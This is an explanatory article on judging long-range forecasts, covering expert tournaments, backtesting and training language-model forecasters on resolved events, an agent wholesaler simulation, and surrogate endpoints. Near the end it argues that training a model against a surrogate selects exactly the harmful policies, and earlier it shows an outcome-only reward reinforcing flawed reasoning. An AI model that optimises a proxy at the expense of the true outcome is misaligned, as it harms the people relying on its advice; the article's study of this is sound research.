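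A better reason to trust them in 2002 would have been that the subject suited expertise. Tetlock and colleagues discuss political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that expertise helps most when events follow causes that are regular but not obvious. Building a nuclear bomb requires certain technology and a government that wants one, and specialists can track both. Borders change for many reasons, and few people know the details of disputes in Sudan, Canada and the Caucasus. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them. The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was 5 to 10 years away, and North Korea held its first test nine years later.

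### How yearly risks add up

Forecasts for 25 years or more also require arithmetic that people often get wrong. Suppose an event has the same chance f of happening each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of avoiding it for T years is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times, so the chance that it happens at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, its chance of happening within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts that give the wrong answer: adding up the yearly chances, which gives 100%, and averaging them, which gives 1%.

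| Period | Correct formula | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 10% | 1% |
| 25 years | 22.2% | 25% | 1% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 100% | 1% |

Adding up yearly risks works well over ten years but fails over a century, so someone could use it for short-range forecasts without noticing the problem. A short record is also weak evidence of the yearly risk itself. Ten quiet years have a 90% chance of occurring if the risk is 1% a year, and an 82% chance if it is 2%. Over a century, the chance of at least one event is 63% at the lower risk and 87% at the higher.

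The researchers used two methods, the correct formula and simple addition, to calculate what each person's five-year forecast implied for 10 and 25 years. People's actual answers differed from the formula's results by 8 percentage points on average, and from the results of addition by 10. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts too little for longer periods. For example, someone who gives an event a 20% chance in five years should give it 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

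However, the formula assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly risk. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2% has an average estimate of 1% a year, but should give only about a 43% chance over a century. A forecast below the formula's answer can therefore be reasonable if the forecaster is uncertain about the yearly risk.

In 1997, the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists on nuclear weapons gave average estimates of 5% for 10 years, 11% for 25 and 40% for 100, which all correspond to roughly 0.5% a year. Generalists gave 13%, 18% and 42%. Their 10-year estimate corresponds to about 1.4% a year, so their 100-year estimate was low by comparison. They may have expected the danger to fade, or they may have raised their estimates too little for the longer periods.

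### A tournament on threats to humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Over four months they forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some as far ahead as 2100, and tried to persuade one another.

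By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts working within their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public was much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

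Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

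The largest misses included AI progress. The table shows the average chance that each group gave to the result that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

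*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on tests such as MATH. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

Participants in the 2022 tournament expected too much progress in climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of CO2 from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected slower change than experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made their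 forecasts more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Their overall scores therefore depended on how many questions the organisers asked about each field.

### Accurate people who disagree about 2100

The organisers hoped to use these early results to judge forecasts about 2100. If the most accurate participants had estimated much higher or lower risks than the others, that would have been a reason to move toward their view. The Forecasting Research Institute found that short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with all estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

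This means that favouring the most accurate participants would hardly change the overall forecast. Short-range skill could still be useful over longer periods, since nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are right. The measured correlations may be too low, because luck affects any score based on 38 questions and nearly all the participants were fairly skilled. A group that included the educated public would have varied more in accuracy.

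Tetlock's nuclear specialists scored better than the generalists on forecasts of nuclear war over 10 and 25 years. But the two groups' 100-year forecasts differ by only two percentage points, so trusting only the specialists would give almost the same estimate.

People who agree about the near future can also disagree about the distant one. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that experts in the tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-term threats from AI. Four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, so near-term results could provide little evidence about whether their long-run forecasts were right. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that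 confirms their views, and do so more freely when a result that could embarrass them is far off. Reciprocal scoring can give forecasters an earlier incentive by rewarding them for predicting one another's forecasts, but it doesn't show whether those forecasts are correct.

### Skeptics and moderate optimists

Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps in the debate over long-range forecasting. Radical Skeptics think it is futile, because tiny changes can send history in a new direction and nobody can detect them in time. Moderate Meliorists expect accuracy to fall faster for some subjects than for others, so that some things remain predictable decades ahead.

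Meliorists can cite the specialists' success on nuclear weapons. They can also cite the border forecasts, which beat the frequency rule after 25 years, although Skeptics can reply that expertise made no difference to those forecasts. Muehlhauser describes further evidence from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later forecasting tournament. Superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as at 125 days, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at 375 days. The superforecasters' short-range skill therefore carried over to about a year, but this is only weak evidence about forecasts over decades.

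Skeptics have a strong argument about rare disasters, because a single run of history can't show whether forecasters were right about the risk or lucky. The nuclear specialists scored well on nuclear war because they gave it a low probability and it didn't happen. If someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. The writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors have accused superforecasting research of claiming to assess such extreme events through sports-like tournaments. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) rejects this description and argues that people can both improve probability estimates and raise awareness of systemic risk.

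To make the debate easier to settle, Tetlock and colleagues propose that each side state in advance what it expects a new study to find. They measure the value of expertise by dividing the average difference between experts' and generalists' Brier scores by the standard deviation of those differences. In their example, Skeptics might expect a value of zero beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and Meliorists might expect 0.20, give or take 0.15. Across all horizons, the value in the existing data was 0.40 for nuclear weapons and about −0.08 for borders, where generalists did slightly better.

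How far these results favour the Meliorists depends on how many of the comparisons are independent. If both expectations are treated as bell curves, with an allowance for sampling error, the nuclear result favours the Meliorists by about 33 to 1 when all 126 comparisons count as independent. The odds drop to about 3 to 1 if the comparisons are worth only 25 independent ones, which is more realistic for 23 candidates. On the same assumption, the border result favours the Skeptics by about 2 to 1, which cancels most of the Meliorists' lead.

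More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including ones about global temperature and the cost of hydrogen. They will give the first indication of whether the participants who did best over three years are still ahead after eight.

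## AI forecasters tested and trained on known outcomes

A language model learns nothing new once its training ends, so researchers can test its forecasts on events that have happened since. They can't do this with people for the years from 1997 to 2022, because people already know what happened. If a model's training data stop in early 2025, researchers can ask it in 2026 about events in late 2025 and check the answers immediately. In this kind of test, called a backtest, a forecaster answers past questions using only information available at the time. Developers can also train models on such questions, using real outcomes instead of raters' opinions.

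Using known outcomes to test or train an AI forecaster works only if the model doesn't already know them. The method also covers only the period after the model's training data ends, which for a current model is rarely more than a year or two.

### Questions that give away their answers

Researchers choose backtest questions after the events, and their choice can reveal the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not have been known before then. If a researcher uses the question in 2025 because its answer is already known, a model that knows the year can work out that the answer is no.

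Distant deadlines cause the opposite problem. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another set were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when they had resolved. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, which would mean waiting 25 years to use a question about the next 25 years.

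Some researchers have language models write questions from old news articles. Because the news mostly covers things that happened, the questions can give away their answers. A question in one such set asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that set were too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective. Even weak classifiers used such clues to answer more than 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions correctly.

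### Leaks from searches and from memory

Forecasting systems usually search the news before answering, so researchers limit the search to pages dated before a cutoff. But websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using later data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that date filters are not good enough for a credible backtest and recommends stronger safeguards or frozen copies of the web from known dates.

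Deleting every page that reveals the outcome can also distort a test. An article that now reports the result may have suggested a different outcome before it was updated. A forecaster at the time would have read that misleading version, but the backtest leaves out both versions.

A model's training data may extend past the cutoff its developer states. OpenAI gives GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, and the model normally answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a November visit in October. The model's release date is a safer cutoff to assume, because developers rarely change a model after releasing it under a given version name.

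### How much a leak is worth

Researchers often check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the models' training data ended, so the training data couldn't have contained the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, a pattern researchers usually attribute to a leak. The scores probably fell because the information in a model's training data gradually goes out of date.

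Even a partial leak can improve a score a lot. Suppose a model's honest forecast is p and the result is y, which is 1 or 0. A leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the result:

leaked forecast = (1 − w)p + wy

A leak that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the actual outcome multiplies the error by (1 − w) and therefore the Brier score by (1 − w)². For example, a forecast of 40% made without the leak scores 0.36 if the event happens. A leak that moves it halfway to the outcome, to 70%, reduces the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement.

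Zhang and Stadie tested this by deliberately leaking outcomes to a language model. They trained two copies of the model on the same texts, including invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's reports. They randomly varied the number of reports per question from 0 to 64. A single report that included the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 reports by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. Leaks inflated scores most on the hardest questions. With 64 reports, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

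They then looked for a sudden drop in performance at each model's training cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should go out of date gradually. They found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). They found no significant drop for the other leading models they tested, but these tests could have missed leaks that raised performance by less than about 0.05.

### Training on resolved events

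Once researchers have questions with known outcomes, they can use them for training. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

1. They chose a date and collected news published up to then.
2. Software used that news to write a yes-or-no question about a later event.
3. The model read the news, reasoned about the question and gave a probability. It did this four times.
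4. A second language model looked up what had happened. In a live forecast, this step would be the wait.
5. Each forecast received a log score, which is ln(p) if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not.
6. The training software subtracted the average score of the four attempts from each one. It then made the reasoning behind above-average attempts more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose the four forecasts are 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their log scores are about −1.20, −0.69, −0.51 and −0.22, which average −0.66. The training reinforces the last two attempts and discourages the first two. If the true chance was 50%, the second forecast was the best, and the training has pushed the model away from it. Such errors average out only over many questions, because the log score, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts on average, not on every question.

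No rater judges how convincing the reasoning sounds, so training doesn't reward the model for persuading anyone. This is an advantage over RLHF and over simulated hindsight, in which another model generates the outcomes.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, point out that bad reasoning has a 50% chance of giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question. They instead trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, mostly on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Language models drafted about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and automatic checks reduced them to 52,183. Over 40% of the questions that passed the earlier checks still contained the answer in their text. A model trained on questions with these leaks left in became worse at forecasting.

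Their model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A correct guess made with 5% confidence scores only about 0.10, so training on this score alone did little to reward attempts at hard questions, and the resulting model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When the researchers added a full point for any correct answer, that share fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so it doesn't reward exaggerated confidence.

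In both studies, the developers chose which articles the model read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let a model do its own searches during training and used several filters to block information from after the question's date. Their questions came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events.

| Study | Model | Training questions | Time to outcome | Results after training |
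|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Days to several weeks | Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions, and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 generated ones |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 54,000 | At least a month after the latest article | Better score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 | 7 to 90 days | Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128 on 265 questions |

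Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

The 27% improvement on the Metaculus questions is large, and the trained model also beat a version of Qwen3 with seven times as many parameters, which had a Brier score of 0.211. But the untrained model was a weak starting point. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693. The untrained model's Brier score was barely better than that, and its log score of −0.721 was worse. Training halved the model's calibration error on these questions, so much of the gain may have come from making it less overconfident.

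Some of the answers may also have been in the model's training data. Turtel and colleagues tested on forecasts dated from February 2025 onwards, but Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 and hasn't officially said when its training data ends. Chandak and colleagues were more careful and tested only on events from May to August 2025, after that release. In one of their smaller trials, training on 20,000 questions raised the share of right answers on 207 validation questions from 19.3% to 22.4%, or about six more right answers. The score, which also depends on confidence, rose from −0.009 to 0.086. Here too, training seems to have improved the model's confidence estimates more than its accuracy.

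### A lead of 0.002

Afifi and colleagues report that their trained model outperformed every leading model they tested. Its Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and it cost about 5% as much.

A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is almost no evidence that one model is better. If the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question, as in the earlier example, its average has a standard error of about 0.009. The 95% confidence interval then runs from −0.016 to 0.020. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.002 would take about 44,000 independent questions, according to the sample-size formula. This result would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation were below about 0.017, which would require the two models to make nearly identical forecasts. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, leaking one news report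 per question improved the score by five times as much as this difference.

The lead grew to 0.007 on 104 questions that bettors in the market considered uncertain, which is still only about half a standard error on the same assumption. The trained model's leads of 0.019 to 0.032 over the other three models are more likely to be real. The low cost is a useful result even if the two best models are equally accurate.

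However, both models scored slightly worse than someone who always says 50%. The researchers counted a refusal to answer as a score of 0.25, where lower is better, so a model that refused every question would have scored better than both. They had deliberately left out easy questions, but the market's own prices still scored 0.189.

One transcript, from a version of the test in which market prices were available, shows how a model can score well despite poor reasoning. The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, and the model had information only up to 11 June. In its notes, the trained model treated the 2024 presidential election as still to come. It gave the meeting a 20% chance. No meeting took place, so it received an excellent score of 0.04. A reward based only on the outcome would have reinforced this reasoning if the other attempts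 had scored worse.

### Comparisons with human forecasters

People's forecasts can also leak into a test. Many questions come from websites that publish the crowd's current probability, so a model can match human forecasters by copying them. In the Polymarket test, hiding the market price worsened the leading models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075. That is more than twice the 0.025 gap between superforecasters and the public in *ForecastBench*'s 2024 results, though the two tests used different questions.

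*ForecastBench* has fewer obvious leaks than other tests, according to Paleka and colleagues, because it asks about events that haven't happened yet. But it scores answers to questions that are still open against the crowd's forecast, so a system that looks up this forecast could get a near-perfect score. Also, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues list by source come from one database of armed conflicts and follow a few templates, such as whether violence in a region will increase. A model that matches superforecasters on this mix may simply be good at extending recent statistics.

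*ForecastBench* is also too new to show much about long-range forecasts. It appeared in 2024, so it can have scored forecasts only up to about two years ahead. Even if a model equals the superforecasters' score of 0.096, that is evidence only of its skill at forecasting weeks, months and perhaps a year or two ahead.

Rankings can also reward gambling. A model answering questions in September 2024 about American politics in 2025 could average its forecasts over both possible winners of the presidential election, or it could assume that one candidate would win and answer every question accordingly. A model that bets on one candidate has about an even chance of beating a model that averages on most of the questions. If researchers compare many models, the top one has probably made some lucky bets. Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating the test from several starting dates, so that no single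 election decides the ranking.

### Ninety days in a simulated business

Another way to avoid the wait is to simulate the consequences. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had AI agents buy fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. Some effects of a bad decision appear only weeks later. In two thirds of the tasks, customers who receive less than they ordered gradually order less, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short lose the wholesaler two thirds of a customer's business. The records show only what people bought, so they leave out sales lost to empty shelves. Each simulated morning starts a new conversation, so the agent knows about earlier events only from its records and notes.

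Sixteen leading models completed 859 valid runs. Only three made a higher average profit than a simple fixed rule for reordering stock, which made $6,412. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749. A program that follows experienced wholesalers' practices made $10,795.

The agents often failed to act on what they had noticed. Nine of the models completed 323 runs in which customers could react to short deliveries. The agent linked falling orders to its own deliveries in 21.4% of these runs, and it also protected all its customers from further shortages within three days in only 3.7% of them. In 107 of the 136 cases where agents wrote down a demand forecast, they stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. An evaluator who scored only the forecasts would have missed this failure, which matters for any system that gives advice as well as predictions.

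The simulator can restart a business from any morning and repeat the same later events, so researchers can see what would have happened after a different decision. In 50 cases, two models wrote after a shortage that they should order more, but they ordered more in only eight. Profits were higher in replays that added the missing orders.

Bansal and colleagues used these replays to train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They took a saved run by a stronger model, restarted it on a morning between days 60 and 85, and had the smaller model finish the quarter four times. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final profit beat the original run's and 0 otherwise. An earlier method, which rewarded good stocking decisions day by day, had raised the daily scores but lowered the 90-day profit.

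The researchers then tested the model on a business that they had kept out of training. Over 12 simulated quarters, its average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495. The 95% confidence interval for this $1,489 improvement runs from about −$730 to $3,710. The change in behaviour was clearer than the change in profit. The trained model cancelled its protection for customers an average of 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8. But it kept too little stock to support that protection and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra.

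The training covered only the last 5 to 30 days of each quarter, which left out the early decisions whose effects take longest to appear. The researchers list restarting the simulation from earlier mornings as a next step. The results also depend on rules the researchers wrote into the simulator, such as how quickly a disappointed customer leaves, and nobody knows the equivalent rule for how voters will react to a pension reform in 2045.

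### Predictions built on predictions

When no simulator exists, developers can train a world model on records of past actions and their results. A common method, which ACE2 uses for the weather, bases each prediction on the previous one, so an early mistake can affect every later prediction.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, compared this with a method that takes all the planned actions at once and lists the changes each would cause. They tested both on text adventure games, among other tasks. The table shows the average error in predicting the game's score.

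| Steps ahead | One step at a time | All steps at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.217 | 1.276 |
| 5 | 1.039 | 1.412 |
| 10 | 1.870 | 1.642 |
| 15 | 3.039 | 2.105 |
| 20 | 4.689 | 2.204 |

The step-by-step model was far more accurate one step ahead but less than half as accurate 20 steps ahead. A developer who tested only the first five steps would have chosen the less accurate model for 20-step forecasts.

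The researchers also tested both methods on a simulated company. The step-by-step model's accuracy fell from 92.5 out of 100 at one step to 70.3 at ten, while the new method's fell from 93.8 to 81.7. Planting a false fact about the company's finances reduced a step-by-step model's accuracy by 8 to 14 points at every distance, and the new method's by an average of 1.7 points.

These are small artificial worlds with fixed rules, so the rates at which accuracy falls in them don't apply to real history. A forecast of a long-term average, such as global temperature, can also be accurate even if it gets details wrong.

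### From weeks to decades

Developers would like to train a forecaster on questions that resolve within weeks and then ask it about 2060. Some of what a model learns this way carries over to other tasks. Turtel and colleagues trained only on generated questions, but their model improved more on questions written by people than on generated ones. Chandak and colleagues found that their training also improved calibration on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, which involve no forecasting. A model trained to be less overconfident about next month may also be less overconfident about the next 30 years. Superforecasters' skill also carried over to questions that took about a year to resolve.

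But the right level of confidence depends on the time span. An event with a 5% chance each year has about a 0.4% chance of happening within a month and a 79% chance within 30 years. A model trained on one-month questions gets very good scores by predicting that almost nothing will change, but the same habit would produce very poor forecasts over 30 years. Models do pick up such habits. In the planted-leak experiment, 83% of the outcomes in the invented news reports were "no", and the model that read them started to favour "no" in general, which lowered its scores on later questions.

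Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem with training on events in date order. Once a model has learned from events in January to May, a question about June is only a month ahead, even if its original training data ended a year earlier. So the training teaches short-range forecasting, however long the series of events. Chandak and colleagues noticed no real difference between date order and random order, but they measured short-range accuracy, which this problem wouldn't necessarily harm.

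Their test gives a little evidence about longer periods. All the models became gradually less accurate from May to August 2025, as events moved further from their training data, but the trained models stayed more accurate than the untrained versions throughout. This suggests that the benefit of training lasts at least a few months. However, the models could read news from up to a month before each event, so even the August questions did not require a forecast several months ahead. For questions that resolve as late as 2028, the researchers could check only whether the model's answers were consistent with one another.

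The evidence therefore suggests that a model's general caution about its own knowledge may carry over from questions that resolve in weeks to ones that take years. Its knowledge of how fast the world changes probably doesn't, because a model can't learn about slow changes from questions that end before those changes are visible.

A backtest over several years could show how much of the benefit remains at longer ranges. FutureSearch, a company that works on AI forecasting, describes a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train a language model only on data up to 2019 and ask it to predict later events such as the pandemic. Researchers could give one copy of such a model extra training on questions that resolved within weeks of being asked, all before the end of 2019, and leave another copy without it. Both copies would then forecast events one, three and six years ahead. The researchers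 would compare them with each other and with the simple rules of predicting no change or a continuing trend, which beat most individual participants in the 2022 tournament. If short-range training reduced the Brier score by 0.07 at one month and by 0.06 at six years, that would be good evidence for transfer. If the gain vanished by the third year, developers would have little reason to trust such training for forecasts about 2060.

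The model would be far weaker than current ones, since it couldn't learn from anything written after 2019. The experiment would test a training method, and developers would have to assume the method works similarly on better models. They would also need to keep later knowledge out of the training data, for example by excluding pages edited after 2019.

Using a single starting date would also be a problem, because the pandemic affected so many of the outcomes. In the earlier example, a correlation of only 0.01 between questions made it impossible to detect a gap smaller than about 0.042, so researchers might miss a gain that had shrunk from 0.07 to 0.035. They could repeat the experiment with models whose data end in 2005, 2010 and 2015. This would cover different crises and allow forecasts of up to 20 years, though models with earlier cutoffs would have less text to learn from.

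## Early measurements used in place of the final outcome

When an outcome is years away, doctors, economists and technology companies often use a surrogate, an earlier measurement that they believe predicts the outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, measure whether a tumour shrinks, because comparing survival takes much longer. An evaluator of pension advice could measure people's savings after two years instead of their incomes after thirty, and developers could train a model on those measurements.

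An early surrogate is a real consequence of what people did, unlike a rater's opinion. But an action can improve the surrogate and still make the final outcome worse.

### Prentice's criterion

A measurement can predict an outcome well and still be a bad surrogate. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). If a treatment has no effect on the true outcome, a test using the surrogate should find no effect either, apart from chance. To achieve this, the surrogate has to capture the whole relationship between treatment and outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

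P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Suppose two cancer patients take different drugs and their tumours shrink by the same amount. Prentice's criterion for using tumour shrinkage in place of survival requires that the two patients have the same chance of survival. If one drug also damages the heart, the criterion is not met, even if tumour size and survival are closely related in other patients. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*, a review of cancer research, calls the criterion scientifically sound but impractical for most trials.

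### The surrogate index

Economists have extended the idea to combine several early measurements. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Take older records that contain both the early measurements and the final outcome. Use them to estimate the average outcome for people with given early results and a given background. This estimate is the surrogate index.
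2. Run a new experiment, collect the early measurements and calculate the index for each person in the treated and control groups.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose a city tries smaller classes and wants to know the effect on high school graduation. In records of earlier students, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. If the smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2, or 4 percentage points. The earlier records don't need to include any smaller classes.

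The method relies on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: the treated and control groups differ only by chance or in characteristics that the researchers have recorded. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measurements, and no hidden factor distorts the link between those measurements and the outcome.
- Comparability: people with the same early results and background have the same outcomes, on average, in the old records and in the new experiment.

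Athey and colleagues show that an evaluator cannot test the surrogacy and comparability assumptions with the two datasets, because the old records don't list who received the treatment and the new experiment has no final outcomes yet. The evaluator therefore has to defend both assumptions with knowledge of the subject, or wait for the final outcomes.

### Nine years from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, whose participants had already been followed for nine years. In Riverside County, the original experiment had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

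The researchers then pretended not to know Riverside's long-term results. They built the index from the employment, earnings and welfare payments of 13,725 people in three other locations during the first few quarters, and applied it to Riverside. The table compares the index's estimates with those from a simpler approach that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

| Early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate |
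|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 quarters | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the simpler approach gave an estimate almost double that result. The programme's effect on employment faded over time, and the index accounted for much of this decline because early jobs in the other counties had not always lasted.

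The index also had a standard error of 0.6, half that of the original experiment. (The paper's abstract gives a smaller reduction, 35%.) The index is more precise because it leaves out later ups and downs in employment that the early measurements don't predict. But the standard error reflects only chance variation, not the possibility that the assumptions are false. When Athey and colleagues dropped surrogacy and kept the other assumptions, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

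The full results were available, so the researchers could check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no significant violation of surrogacy. The comparability assumption failed because people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early results. This probably did little harm, because a constant gap between locations lowers employment equally in the treated and control groups and cancels out when they are compared. It would have mattered more if an early job had led to lasting work in one county and not in another.

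The test was also easier than a thirty-year forecast would be. The first six quarters were part of the nine-year average and account for about 30% of the total effect. Only the full record showed that six quarters were enough. An evaluator who had stopped after one quarter would have estimated an effect of 1.1 points, which is badly wrong despite its small standard error of 0.3.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. This could help with pension reforms that resemble past ones, but the library would have no entries for the collapse of an Antarctic ice sheet.

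### Better heart rhythms and more deaths

Survivors of a heart attack who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore had reason to hope that suppressing those beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs initially suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 patients, 75% of those who tried them. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

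After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos (3.0%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated (Journal Watch, 1991).

An evaluator who scored the drugs by their effect on heart rhythm would have recommended them. Premature beats did predict deaths, but the drugs also affected survival in some other way that the trial's researchers could not explain. Listing the known side effects therefore couldn't have prevented the mistake.

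One famous failure doesn't show how often surrogates mislead, and people can overgeneralize from it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the result to patients with other heart conditions without direct evidence. The deaths came quickly enough for the researchers to notice them and stop the drugs while the trial was still running. If the harm had taken thirty years to appear, millions of patients might have taken the drugs before anyone detected it.

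### Training against a surrogate

A surrogate can give the wrong direction for an effect. Suppose a government judges pension policies by how much people have saved after two years. In old data, each unit of savings adds 0.5 to an index of welfare in retirement. A new policy adds 2 units of savings by pushing people to skip medical care, which lowers their later welfare by 1.5. Judged by savings, the policy appears to raise welfare by 1, although its net effect is to lower it by 0.5.

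- predicted effect = 0.5 × 2 = +1
- true effect = 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.5

If policies like the harmful one above are rare, the surrogate can still work well on average. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible policies are like it, and the other 990 affect welfare only through savings, which they raise by 0 to 1 unit, or 0.5 on average. For a policy chosen at random, the average predicted effect is about 0.26 and the average true effect is about 0.24, so an evaluator would find the surrogate almost unbiased.

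If developers then train a model to recommend the policy with the highest predicted effect, it will always recommend one of the ten harmful policies, which have a predicted effect of +1 and a true effect of −0.5. The old data haven't changed, but training has selected exactly the cases where the surrogate fails.

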